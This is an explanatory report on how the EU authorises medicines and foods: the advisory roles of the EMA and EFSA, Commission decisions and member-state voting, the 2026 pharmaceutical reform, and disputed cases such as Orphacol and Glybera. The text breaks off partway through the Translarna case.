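# Scientific opinions and authorisation decisions in the EU: medicines, food and the AI Office

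## Who advises and who decides on medicines and food in the EU, and why are they different bodies?

In the European Union (EU), companies need official permission before they can sell a new medicine, a genetically modified food or a new food additive. For many of these products, the European Commission, the EU's executive, grants permission that applies in all 27 member states. Before the Commission decides, scientists at a specialised agency examine the evidence and issue a formal scientific conclusion, called an opinion. Only the Commission's decision, which is a separate legal act, binds companies and governments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which began work in 1995 and is now based in Amsterdam, gives opinions on medicines. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), based in Parma, gives opinions on food, animal feed, pesticides and genetically modified crops.

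Ordinary food needs no permission before it is sold, and national authorities, rather than the EU, still license many medicines, including most generics. The EU procedure is compulsory for biotechnological medicines and for new treatments of certain diseases, such as cancer, diabetes and AIDS, as Gehring and Krapohl explain in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (2007). Makers of other innovative medicines can choose it.

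### The bodies and their powers

Within the EMA, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) gives the opinions on medicines for people. Its members mostly come from the national medicines regulators, though they sit in a personal capacity. Two of them, the rapporteurs, lead the work on each application with staff from their home agencies. They need this help because the average application runs to about 250,000 pages, according to Gehring and Krapohl. The European Parliament had wanted a committee of independent scientists instead. Gehring and Krapohl doubt that this would have made the EMA stronger, because scientists without a regulator's support would have to rely on private institutes, some of which take industry money.

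EFSA instead recruits its experts by open call, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), known as the General Food Law. They sit on eleven panels, each covering a field such as pesticides, food additives or genetically modified organisms. A panel has at most 21 members, who serve five-year terms. Neither their governments nor their employers may give them instructions that conflict with their independence. Panels act by majority and must record minority views. Commission officials may attend meetings but "shall not seek to influence discussions".

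Neither agency normally tests the product. The applicant must show that it is safe and supply the studies. A company could therefore commission several studies and submit only the favourable ones. To prevent this, amendments adopted in 2019 require companies to notify EFSA of a study when they commission it, and an application that omits a notified study without good reason is invalid. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission may also ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify the evidence.

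The EMA can recommend that the Commission authorise or refuse a medicine, and EFSA can conclude that a product is safe, unsafe or not shown to be safe, but the Commission decides whether either can go on the market. The Commission cannot bypass the EMA, because companies apply to the agency directly, and Gehring and Krapohl found that the Commission kept no scientific staff of its own to check the agency's opinions. Committees of member-state representatives vote on the Commission's draft decisions and can block one if enough of them oppose it, but they cannot issue a decision themselves. The European Parliament and the Council, which together write the underlying laws, can object that a draft goes beyond the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft, but may keep it. National governments still decide what their health systems pay for medicines.

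The EMA works under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), which a new law will soon replace. The new law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the paediatric research body EPTRI. Under the reform, the EMA will reduce its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping the CHMP.

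### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

The split between adviser and decision-maker is based on a distinction between two kinds of work. The General Food Law defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of a harmful health effect. Risk assessment is the scientific work of establishing this risk in four steps. For a new sweetener, assessors would ask whether the substance can cause harm (hazard identification), how the harm depends on the dose (hazard characterisation) and how much of it people would consume (exposure assessment). They would then combine the answers into an estimate of the risk to consumers (risk characterisation).

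Risk management is deciding what to do about the result. The Commission might allow the sweetener, cap the amount in each product, require a warning on the label or keep it off the market. Article 6 of the General Food Law requires risk managers to take into account the results of risk assessment, "in particular" EFSA's opinions, along with "other factors legitimate to the matter under consideration". The article does not list these factors, but the preamble mentions societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors and the feasibility of controls. A food could in principle pass its risk assessment and still be refused authorisation because inspectors had no practical way to enforce the conditions of its use.

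The Commission must "take into account" EFSA's opinion, so it cannot ignore the opinion but need not agree with it. Article 6 sets no threshold for how serious an economic or ethical concern must be to outweigh a finding of safety. Article 7 adds the precautionary principle, which, unlike those concerns, starts from the scientific assessment. Where an assessment has identified a possible harm to health and scientific uncertainty persists, the authorities may take provisional protective measures, which must be proportionate and which they must review within a reasonable time.

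Medicines law leaves much less room for non-scientific considerations than food law does. The criteria are a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, with narrow exceptions for moral concerns such as those Ireland raised about abortion drugs. Gehring and Krapohl note that the finances of the drug industry and the budgets of health systems are not supposed to count. The CHMP's work still goes beyond risk assessment in the food-law sense, because effective drugs tend to have side effects and the committee must judge how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit. Its opinion is therefore a recommendation for or against authorisation, whereas EFSA's is usually a finding about safety. The Commission would contradict the CHMP's conclusion if it refused a medicine the committee had recommended, but it can refuse a food that EFSA considers safe on other grounds while accepting the whole opinion.

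### How the member states vote

Committees of member-state representatives vote on the Commission's drafts of these decisions, in a system called comitology. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the rules. A Commission official chairs each committee but has no vote. Decisions on health and safety normally go through the examination procedure, in which a Standing Committee for the field concerned votes first. If necessary, there is another vote in the Appeal Committee, where governments can send more senior representatives. The chair can also hold a vote without a meeting by circulating a draft in writing, and any government that neither objects nor explicitly abstains before the deadline counts as having agreed.

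Both committees vote by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. A majority against a draft must meet the same threshold, so a vote can easily produce neither. If 14 governments support a draft, five oppose it and eight abstain, the supporters are one state short and the opponents are ten short. EU law calls this result "no opinion", which is confusing because the term describes a deadlock among governments and the scientific opinion may have been clear.

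| Result of the vote | In the Standing Committee | In the Appeal Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for the draft | The Commission must adopt it | The Commission must adopt it |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it, but may amend it or go to the Appeal Committee | The Commission may not adopt it |
| Neither (no-opinion vote) | On health and safety, the Commission may not adopt it, but may amend it or go to the Appeal Committee | The Commission may adopt it |

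After a failed first vote, the Commission has one month to refer the draft to the Appeal Committee or two months to submit an amended version to the Standing Committee. The Appeal Committee must respond within two months of a referral. If it is also deadlocked, the Commission "may adopt" the draft under Article 6 of the regulation.

The word "may" was new in 2011. Under the previous rules, the Commission had to adopt its proposal if governments could not agree for or against it, according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). The present wording gives it a choice. The preamble to the 2011 regulation says that in sensitive sectors, including food safety, the Commission will as far as possible avoid going against a "predominant position" among governments in the Appeal Committee. However, a preamble guides the reading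 of a law without creating duties of its own, and a deadlocked committee often has no predominant position. The Commission accepted in its 2015 review that where a product cannot be sold without authorisation, it still has to say yes or no within a reasonable period.

Deadlock is rare overall. The European Commission counted 1,946 Standing Committee votes in 2012, of which 82, or about 4%, ended without a qualified majority for or against. Genetically modified crops are the major exception. Every vote on authorising them between the 2003 law on genetically modified food and feed and the 2015 review ended in deadlock. In 2017 the Commission proposed changing the Appeal Committee's voting rules to make deadlocks less likely and governments' positions clearer (Mańko, *Reform of the Comitology Regulation*, 2021), but the 2011 voting rules still apply. Under some older food laws, an earlier procedure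 still allows the European Parliament to veto a measure.

### Why the experts do not decide

From the 1970s, a company with a licence for a medicine in one member state could ask others to recognise it. If they objected, a European committee of experts, the forerunner of the CHMP, gave a non-binding opinion. Governments regularly refused to recognise one another's licences, because each was responsible for the safety of medicines at home and preferred its own regulator's judgment. Gehring and Krapohl describe the approach as "a complete failure". Since non-binding advice had not produced a common market, in 1993 the EU created both the agency and a single authorisation valid in every member state.

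Gehring and Krapohl also give a reason for keeping the scientific work independent of politicians. A government facing a particular application comes under pressure from a manufacturer that has spent heavily on trials, or from patients desperate for a cure. Its long-term interest is in consistent and fairly strict standards, which patients can trust and companies can plan around. By handing the assessment to an agency, governments commit themselves to such standards before the pressure arrives. This is a good argument for an independent assessor, but its logic also supports letting the agency make the decision.

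The push for independent scientific advice on food came from the scandal over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. In March 1996 the British government announced that it had probably passed to people. The committees that had advised the Commission on BSE were attached to the Commission itself, which also managed the beef market. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that the Commission had put that market ahead of public health, and that British members had carried too much weight in the veterinary committee. The General Food Law of 2002 transferred the work of the Commission's scientific committees to EFSA. Its preamble refers to "recent food crises" without naming BSE, says the old system could no longer meet the demands on it, and gives consumer confidence as a reason for EFSA's independence.

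The scientists were moved out of the Commission because of BSE, but the power to decide stayed there for other reasons. The Commission gave these in its White Paper on Food Safety of January 2000, which proposed the new authority. It argued that transferring regulatory power to an independent body would dilute democratic accountability, and that the Commission needed that power to meet its responsibilities under the treaties. It added that such a transfer would require changing the treaties.

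The legal objection goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the European Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two outside bodies run a system of levies on scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, because a delegate with wide discretion would be making policy choices that the treaties entrust to somebody else. The EMA and EFSA were created by ordinary legislation, not by the treaties, and Gehring and Krapohl cite this rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, as having ruled out any extensive transfer of formal decision-making power to such bodies.

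An EU agency can have the power to make decisions itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Cologne, is the same legal type of agency as those for medicines and food, but it certifies aircraft itself. EASA examines the design of a new airliner and issues the type certificate, without a Commission decision or a vote of member states on the individual aircraft. It can also act against aircraft already in service. In March 2019, after two crashes, it suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights in Europe on its own authority.

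Authorising a medicine involves more discretion than certifying an aircraft, which gives some support to the legal explanation, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Certification means checking an aircraft against detailed technical requirements, while authorising a medicine means weighing benefit against harm. However, EASA has to exercise judgment whenever a design contains something the existing requirements do not cover, and the CHMP works within fixed legal criteria and extensive technical guidance. Gehring and Krapohl counted 146 guidelines in force in June 2003. The Court has also become less strict about giving agencies discretion. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities markets agency to ban short selling (bets on a falling share price) in emergencies, because legislators had set precise conditions for the power.

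The Meroni doctrine therefore probably does not prevent the EU from letting the EMA authorise medicines, provided the law sets tight criteria. It would be a more serious obstacle to letting EFSA make decisions on food if EFSA had to weigh ethical or economic factors that no technical standard can settle. The better explanation for why the EMA only advises is that national governments wanted to keep control over authorisations. During the reform that led to the 2004 regulation, the Commission proposed cutting back the member states' vote on medicines because it seemed to serve no important function in practice. The governments refused to give it up and accepted only a change that made it harder for them to block a draft decision.

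### Departure, return and delay

Because one body gives the opinion and another makes the decision, the decision can differ from the opinion in ways that a count of refusals would not show.

A *departure* is a Commission decision to refuse a product that the experts' final opinion supported, or to authorise one that it opposed. In food, a refusal also counts as a departure if the Commission accepts EFSA's science but relies on another legitimate factor. Only the final opinion counts, so if a company asks the CHMP to re-examine a negative opinion, the committee reverses itself and the Commission follows the new opinion, there is no departure. A disagreement between two scientific bodies is not a departure either. EFSA must try to resolve such a conflict with the other body and, if they fail, publish a joint report with it on the reasons.

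A *return* occurs when the Commission sends an opinion back to the experts for reconsideration. If the Commission has scientific doubts about an opinion on medicines, it should return it because, according to Gehring and Krapohl, it may not amend or ignore the opinion on its own. The experts may confirm their view or revise it. If they revise it and the Commission adopts the new version, the decision matches the final opinion. A count of decisions that depart from the experts' opinions would therefore leave this case out, even though the Commission's intervention may have changed the result.

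A *delay* occurs when the Commission has the opinion but has not decided on the application within the time allowed. For medicines the timetable is fairly predictable, with a decision usually following the CHMP's opinion within 67 days, according to Citeline's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*. Where the law sets no such firm limit, the test is the reasonable period that the Commission acknowledged in 2015, so it is harder to say when a delay begins. These products may not be sold without authorisation, so a delay keeps them off the market as a refusal would, but the applicant has no refusal to challenge and no reasons to answer.

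## What happens between an EMA committee's opinion and a Commission decision on a medicine?

Under Regulation 726/2004, the CHMP has 210 days to complete its scientific assessment of a new medicine and give an opinion. The EMA, the Commission and the member states then have 67 days to complete the administrative procedure that turns the opinion into a binding decision.

### From application to opinion

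A company sends its application to the EMA, which checks that the file is complete before the 210-day assessment begins. The lead rapporteur writes a full assessment report, supported by a co-rapporteur. Under the EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), the committee chooses whether the co-rapporteur writes a critique of that report or a second full report. During the assessment, the two rapporteurs may meet the company, with minutes going to the EMA. Other committee members should avoid contact with the company.

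Around day 120, the committee sends the company a list of questions. It might ask for a new analysis of the deaths in a trial, or for proof that a factory can make consistent batches. Under Article 7 of the regulation, the clock stops until the company answers. If problems remain, the clock usually stops again around day 180, and the company may defend its application in person. The 210 days therefore count only the committee's working time, so the company waits longer. For medicines of major public health interest, the CHMP can agree to an accelerated assessment of 150 days.

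The committee tries to reach its opinion by consensus and votes if it cannot. Each member state appoints one voting member, and the committee can add up to five experts of its own choosing, for a maximum of 32 votes. An opinion needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, including absent ones, and members can vote only for or against. If 16 of 32 members support a medicine, nine oppose it and seven are absent, the opinion is negative because the supporters are one vote short. A deadlock in the CHMP therefore produces a negative opinion, whereas the Commission can still authorise a medicine if governments deadlock in the Appeal Committee.

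Members who disagree with the opinion must give their reasons in writing. The EMA attaches the reasons and the members' names to the opinion, and publishes the reasons. An opinion that passed by 17 votes to 15 has the same legal force as a unanimous one, but anyone who wants to challenge it can start from the minority's arguments.

### What the committee may consider

Article 12 requires refusal if the company has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. Quality concerns manufacture, so every batch must contain the right ingredients in the right amounts. When the CHMP weighs benefit against harm, it may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a hay fever tablet.

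The regulation's preamble excludes "economic and other considerations" from this judgment, so a gene therapy that costs a million euros per patient faces the same test as a cheap pill. A new medicine generally does not have to work better than existing ones either. Health systems consider price and added benefit later, so a medicine with EU authorisation may still be unavailable in some countries.

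The same test binds the Commission, so it normally needs a scientific case to refuse a medicine that the CHMP supports.

### Re-examination

A company that disagrees with an opinion, usually because it is negative, can ask the CHMP to re-examine it under Article 9(2). The company has 15 days from receiving the opinion to make the request and 60 days to submit detailed grounds. The committee then has 60 days to reply, so the procedure can add about four months.

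A new rapporteur and co-rapporteur lead the re-examination to make it as independent of the first assessment as possible, although the same committee adopts the result. The committee may reconsider only the points the company has raised, using only data that existed when it gave the first opinion, so a company can argue that the CHMP misread a trial but cannot rely on results from a new one. The company can also ask the committee to consult a scientific advisory group of outside specialists.

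Some companies withdraw their application before the Commission decides. Biogen did so in April 2022 with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, while the CHMP was re-examining its negative opinion. The Commission doesn't decide on withdrawn applications, so a list of its refusals leaves out some medicines that the CHMP rejected.

### From opinion to decision

The EMA has 15 days to send the final opinion and the assessment report to the Commission, the member states and the company (Article 9(3)). A favourable opinion comes with several annexes, including the prescribing information for doctors, the patient leaflet and any conditions on use. The Commission then has 15 days to prepare a draft decision (Article 10(1)). A draft that authorises the medicine must include or refer to these annexes, so the CHMP has already written most of what the decision will contain.

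The draft goes to the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use, where governments normally vote in writing. This step takes up to 22 days. Each government's regulator has a member on the CHMP, so a government that objects may be contradicting its own regulator. After the vote, the Commission has 15 days to adopt the final decision (Article 10(2)). The four steps add up to 67 days. During this time, the company and the national regulators prepare and check translations of the product information.

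Acoramidis, a heart drug sold in Europe as Beyonttra, went through these steps uneventfully. The EMA accepted the application in early 2024, and the CHMP recommended the drug that December, after the 210 days allowed for an uninterrupted assessment had passed. The Commission followed the recommendation about two months later, in February 2025.

The Commission handles these drafts in batches because the CHMP meets monthly, except in August. At its September 2026 meeting, the committee recommended 12 new medicines and new uses for another 11, according to the EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2026).

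### The duty to explain a difference

If the Commission's draft differs from the opinion, Article 10(1) requires it to attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences". The explanation goes to the member states and the company with the draft, so governments can read it before they vote. The requirement covers any difference, even one short of a reversal. For example, if the CHMP recommended a drug for all adults and the Commission's draft limited it to adults under 65, the Commission would have to explain the limit.

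Article 10(1) does not specify how strong the Commission's reasons for departing from an opinion must be, but it makes following the opinion much easier. A draft decision that follows the opinion can rely on the CHMP's report. To depart from it, the Commission has 15 days to write a scientific argument against an opinion that the committee had 210 days to prepare, and it has no scientific staff of its own for this work.

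However, the duty to give reasons applies only once there is a draft. If the Commission does not produce one within the 15 days, Article 10(1) does not require it to explain the delay.

### Returning an opinion to the experts

Article 10 also lets the Commission send an application back to the EMA if a member state has raised "important new questions of a scientific or technical nature" that the opinion did not address. The Commission's deadlines start again when the EMA replies.

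If doctors report several unexpected deaths from liver failure a week after the CHMP recommends a drug, a government could raise the reports during the written vote, and the Commission could ask the EMA whether the deaths change the balance of benefit and risk. A government that thinks the CHMP was too lenient about a known side effect would have a weaker case, because the committee has already addressed that question. An objection to the drug's price would not qualify.

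A re-examination, which the company starts, can use only the old data, but a return is meant for matters that the committee did not consider, so it can bring in new evidence. With a return, the Commission also doesn't have to write its own case against the opinion.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The Commission proposed the reform of EU pharmaceutical law in April 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 11 December 2025, according to the EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. National governments adopted the package in September 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. The Official Journal published the package on 3 December as Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649, EPTRI notes. The new timetable is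 among the provisions that apply only from December 2028.

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures* (2026), the final compromise text from February, keeps the sequence of steps but shortens most of them.

| Step | 2004 regulation | Compromise text |
|---|---|---|
| CHMP gives its opinion | 210 days | 180 days |
| CHMP gives its opinion, accelerated | 150 days | 150 days |
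| Company requests re-examination | 15 days | 12 days |
| EMA sends the final opinion | 15 days | 12 days |
| Commission prepares a draft | 15 days | 12 days |
| Commission adopts the decision after the vote | 15 days | 12 days |

The Commission's original proposal would cut the time from opinion to decision from 67 days to 46, and the whole procedure from 277 days to 226, according to the EMA presentation *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (Berntgen, 2024). The limits in the compromise text fit the 46-day total if the Standing Committee takes no more than ten days. Patients may not notice the full reduction, because the clock still stops while a company answers questions and the CHMP can still ask for more time to analyse the data.

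Under the reform, the CHMP will also take over work that separate committees now do, for example on gene and cell therapies. It will be able to consider evidence that the EMA has obtained independently of the company, which makes it less dependent on the company's file. If the data are too poor to assess, it will be able to end the assessment early, after giving the company a chance to fix the problems. Representatives of patients and health professionals will join the committee. The Commission will select them through a public call, which gives it some influence over who sits on the committee that advises it.

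Under Article 14 of the compromise text, a company can also no longer withdraw an application on its own initiative once the CHMP has given its opinion. Such withdrawals currently keep some negative opinions from becoming refusals, so the Commission's record of refusals should become more complete, and probably longer, even if the experts are no stricter.

Article 15 of the compromise text also widens the grounds for refusing a medicine. At present the CHMP examines a medicine's effects on the environment, but these are not a ground for refusal. They become one under the new text if the company's environmental risk assessment is inadequate or the company has not done enough about the risks it identifies, such as antibiotic residues that could encourage resistant bacteria. An exception applies if the company can justify the gaps and the authorities are satisfied that further studies or protective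 measures after authorisation will be enough. Price is still not a ground for refusal.

Article 13(1) of the compromise text keeps the duty to explain almost word for word. The Commission must still give a detailed explanation when its draft decision differs from the opinion, but it will have 12 days instead of 15 to prepare the draft and the explanation. The text sets no penalty for missing this deadline and does not require the Commission to explain a delay.

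The rule on returns changes more. Article 13(3) keeps the existing route, which depends on a question from a member state. Article 13(1) adds that the Commission may return an opinion "in duly justified cases" without such a question. The text does not define these cases, require the Commission's question to be new or limit how often the Commission may use the power. Article 13 also sets no deadline for the EMA's reply. The Commission will have clearer authority to act on its own scientific doubts, and returning an opinion will be easier to justify than departing from it, which still requires a detailed explanation. However, a medicine the CHMP has already recommended could wait longer for a decision while the experts reconsider it.

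## How often has the Commission departed from the EMA's opinion on a medicine?

The Commission almost never departs from the EMA's opinion on a medicine, and did not do so at all in the first six years of the EU procedure. The clearest departure came in May 2012, when it refused to authorise Orphacol, a drug for rare liver disorders that the CHMP had recommended twice. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013. In most of the other public disputes, the Commission sent the opinion back to the experts or missed its deadline, but then followed their final opinion.

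### The first six years

Gehring and Krapohl report that no draft decision the Commission submitted up to May 2001 deviated from the CHMP's opinion, and they knew of no later deviation when they published in 2007. Their figures come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the first version of the 2004 regulation. By 1 May 2001, the committee of member states had voted on 262 drafts concerning medicines for people and supported all of them, 257 unanimously and five by qualified majority.

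Governments approved 253 of the 262 drafts in writing. Under the rules at the time, a draft passed automatically if no government objected within 30 days. The other nine went to a vote at a meeting. The Commission noted that this happened in the first few procedures, while the system was still new.

The Commission wrote in the same document that it had always followed the agency's opinion "on highly scientific matters". This wording allows for disagreement on other matters, such as whether an application meets the legal conditions. Ten years later, the Commission defended its refusal to authorise Orphacol as a legal assessment.

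The experts seldom disagreed among themselves either. Gehring and Krapohl examined 242 CHMP opinions issued between 1995 and the end of 2002, and found that the committee had adopted only 23 of them, about one in ten, by majority vote and the rest by consensus.

### What a record of zero allows

A departure may have been possible even though none occurred in 262 decisions. If the Commission had a fixed chance *p* of departing from each opinion, the chance of no departures in *n* decisions would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 262 decisions, that value of *p* is about 1.1%.

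If the Commission departed from 1.1% of opinions on average, a run of 262 opinions without a departure would happen only about one time in 20. Higher rates are therefore hard to reconcile with the record, but lower rates fit it easily. At a rate of one in a thousand, such a run would happen about 77% of the time.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every opinion has the same chance of a departure. A drug with weak trial results for a fatal disease is more likely to cause a dispute than a routine vaccine. The 1.1% is therefore an upper limit on the average rate across easy and hard cases. For the 23 opinions that divided the CHMP, a record of no departures is compatible with a rate as high as 12%, so the early record is weak evidence of what the Commission does when the experts disagree.

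The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but one court judgment can affect several medicines, and one medicine can produce several votes. In 2025, for example, governments voted on two draft decisions about the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, both based on the same CHMP opinion. Because the 262 cases are votes on drafts rather than separate medicines, fewer than 262 may be independent, and the true limit may be somewhat higher.

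Extending the limit to later years also assumes that the Commission and its caseload have stayed much the same. The EU's law encouraging drugs for rare diseases came into force only in 2000, so the early record probably contains few of the kind of application that later caused trouble. Trials of rare-disease drugs are often very small because there are few patients to enrol.

The current number of recommendations suggests that the true rate is well below 1.1%. In June 2026, the CHMP recommended six new medicines and new uses for another 12, according to the EMA, and in September it made 23 such recommendations. If those two meetings are typical, the committee makes about 225 a year, and a rate of 1.1% would mean two or three departures every year. That many would be hard to miss, because a company whose recommended drug the Commission refuses has strong reasons to complain publicly and sue.

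### Contested cases since 2010

The table lists five medicines on which the Commission and the CHMP publicly disagreed or the Commission asked the experts to reconsider.

| Medicine | CHMP opinions | What the Commission did | Category | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphacol (rare liver disorders) | Positive in December 2010 and April 2011 | Asked for clarification, then refused authorisation in May 2012 | Departure, after a return and a delay | The experts, after the General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013 |
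| Glybera (rare disorder of fat metabolism) | Negative in June 2011, October 2011 and April 2012, positive in July 2012 | Asked for a new look at a smaller group of patients, then authorised it in October 2012 | Return | Supporters of the drug, after the CHMP changed its opinion |
| Translarna (Duchenne muscular dystrophy) | Negative in September 2023, January 2024, June 2024 and October 2024 | Returned the opinion in May 2024, then refused renewal in March 2025 | Return and delay | The experts |
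| Aplidin (multiple myeloma) | Negative in 2017 and 2018 | Refused it in 2018, then revoked the refusal and returned the opinions in June 2024 | Return | Nobody, because the company withdrew in July 2025 |
| Leqembi (early Alzheimer's disease) | Negative in July 2024, positive in November 2024 | Returned the opinion in January 2025, then authorised it in April 2025 | Return | The experts |

This list is a minimum, especially for returns and delays. A return may become public only through an update on the EMA's website or an announcement by the company, and a decision a few weeks late may go unnoticed.

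### Orphacol

Orphacol contains cholic acid, which treats two rare liver disorders that can kill a child who is not properly treated in the first weeks or months of life. French hospitals had prepared cholic acid for individual patients since 1993. Laboratoires CTRS, a small French company, applied for EU authorisation in October 2009.

A company must normally submit the results of laboratory tests and clinical trials, but under EU law published studies can replace new trials for substances with at least ten years of "well-established medicinal use" in the EU. CTRS relied on this exception. The CHMP recommended authorisation in December 2010 and again in April 2011, after the Commission asked for clarification. Both opinions were unanimous, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Who's Really in Charge of European Drug Registration?* (2013), an anonymous column sympathetic to the company.

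In July 2011, twelve weeks after the second opinion, the Commission sent the member states a draft decision refusing to authorise Orphacol. According to the General Court (2012), the Commission considered that CTRS had not shown ten years of well-established use or supplied comprehensive data on safety and efficacy. The law lets a company submit less than comprehensive data in "exceptional circumstances", but the Commission thought that an applicant relying on well-established use could not also claim these. It added that authorising the drug would circumvent the EU's rules on medicines for children.

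A qualified majority of governments opposed the draft refusal in the Standing Committee in October 2011 and again in the Appeal Committee in November. These votes prevented the Commission from adopting the refusal but did not authorise the drug. In December, the health commissioner, John Dalli, told CTRS that the Commission could not grant the authorisation and, because of the Appeal Committee's vote, could not formally refuse it either.

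CTRS sued in January 2012, arguing that the Commission had unlawfully failed to decide. The Czech Republic, France and the United Kingdom supported the company in court. On 23 April, the day before the hearing, the Commission told the judges that it would put a new draft refusal to the Standing Committee on 8 May. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the Commission had reworded the draft, and the meeting took place on a public holiday without full attendance. This time, the committee reached no qualified majority for or against the refusal.

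Medicines still fell under a transitional provision of the 2011 voting rules, so the Commission could act after a deadlock in the Standing Committee without going to the Appeal Committee. On 22 May 2012, the court announced that it would give judgment on 7 June. The Commission formally refused to authorise Orphacol on 25 May.

The new refusal replaced the position that CTRS was challenging, so the first case ended in July 2012 without a ruling on whether the Commission was right about the drug. The General Court still ordered the Commission to pay the company's costs, citing exceptional circumstances that included the timing of the refusal. CTRS filed a second case within a week.

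In July 2013, the General Court (2013) annulled the refusal. It held that the use of the French hospital preparations counted as well-established use. Hospitals had supplied them on prescription and under strict medical supervision between 1993 and 2007, to meet needs that no other product did. The Commission had argued that this kind of use could not qualify.

The court also held that a company could rely on well-established use and exceptional circumstances together. CTRS had good reasons for not supplying comprehensive data. By the time of the application, doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients, 19 of whom received treatment in France. The CHMP had concluded that a controlled trial would be unethical because it would put patients at risk of severe liver damage or death. The Commission had not contested this.

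The judges also rejected the argument about children's medicines and the protection of innovation, according to Brick Court Chambers' *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (2013). A barrister from the chambers had represented CTRS.

The dispute was therefore mainly about which evidence the law required, not about whether cholic acid worked. In January 2013, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the Commission had made "a legal assessment" and that the court would have the final word, according to Agence Europe's *Orphacol Court of Justice to rule in 2013*. Orphacol still counts as a departure, but it is poor evidence that the Commission is willing to overrule the CHMP on a medical question.

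CTRS had also complained that the Commission broke the comitology rules. The court did not rule on this complaint because it had already found for the company. The judgment therefore did not settle whether the Commission may reword a draft that the Appeal Committee has rejected and keep putting it to the vote until a majority no longer opposes it.

The Commission authorised Orphacol in exceptional circumstances in September 2013 (*Laboratoires CTRS v Commission*, General Court, 2015). This was 29 months after the CHMP's second favourable opinion, whereas the procedure normally takes 67 days from opinion to decision.

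### Glybera

Glybera was a gene therapy for lipoprotein lipase deficiency, an inherited disorder that affects one or two people in a million. Patients cannot break down fat properly and may suffer life-threatening attacks of pancreatitis. The treatment used a virus to carry a working copy of the missing gene into muscle cells.

The CHMP gave a negative opinion in June 2011. The EMA's Committee for Advanced Therapies, which drafts opinions on gene and cell therapies for the CHMP, also opposed the drug at first. During the re-examination it supported approval with further studies after authorisation, but the CHMP repeated its negative opinion in October. Only 27 people had received the treatment. The CHMP doubted that the trials had shown a real benefit to patients, according to the trade publication BioWorld.

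After the rejection, the developer, Amsterdam Molecular Therapeutics, had laid off half its staff. It wrote to every member of the Standing Committee before their meeting on 23 January 2012, asking them not to accept the opinion. The meeting ended without a decision after one member state formally objected, according to the company's account in BioCentury's *Glybera alipogene tiparvovec regulatory update*. The Commission then asked the EMA to reconsider the drug for a smaller group of patients, those with severe or multiple attacks of pancreatitis. The company's chief executive, Jörn Aldag, told BioWorld that the Commission had never before sent back a negative opinion.

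The EMA's *European Medicines Agency maintains recommendation not to grant a marketing authorisation* (2012) announced that the CHMP had considered the smaller group and still advised against authorisation in April 2012. After the CHMP and the Committee for Advanced Therapies discussed the medicine further, the latter adopted a positive draft opinion in June and the CHMP endorsed it in July. The company would have to keep a registry of treated patients so that the EMA could follow their progress. The Commission authorised Glybera in October 2012.

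Glybera is not a departure, since the final decision matched the final opinion, but the drug would probably not have reached the market if the Commission had accepted the October 2011 opinion. The episode could look like political pressure on scientists, because the company had lobbied governments and the CHMP changed its answer within three months of rejecting the drug for the third time. The EMA's *European Medicines Agency recommends first gene therapy for approval* attributed the change to the narrower use and to additional analyses, and cited no new trial.

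The Commission may also have been asking a useful second question rather than telling the CHMP to change its answer. It had asked about the patients with most to gain, and a treatment can have an acceptable balance of benefit and risk for them even if it does not for everyone with the disease. The CHMP did not give way as soon as the Commission intervened, since it still refused in April. One of the agency's own expert committees had favoured approval before the Commission became involved, so sending the opinion back reopened a disagreement among scientists. These facts make this more favourable explanation more likely, although they cannot rule out some effect of pressure.

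Glybera was on the market only briefly, leaving it in 2017 for lack of demand, according to the review *Development and Clinical Translation of Approved Gene Therapy Products for Genetic Disorders*.

### Translarna and Aplidin

In 2024 the Commission sent two sets of negative opinions back to the EMA within five weeks. The first concerned Translarna, a drug for boys with a genetic form of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys muscle and has few treatments. The Commission had given the drug a conditional authorisation in 2014. Such an authorisation lets a drug for an unmet medical need onto the market before the evidence is complete and requires the company to carry out further studies.

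Two such studies failed to confirm that Translarna worked. The CHMP therefore recommended in September 2023 that the Commission not renew the authorisation, and upheld this recommendation in January 2024 after a re-examination. The Commission did not decide within the usual 67 days. On 24 May 2024, 120 days after the January opinion, the Commission asked the committee whether the data were comprehensive enough to judge the drug's benefits and risks, and whether additional evidence from everyday use might change the conclusion (EMA, 2024).

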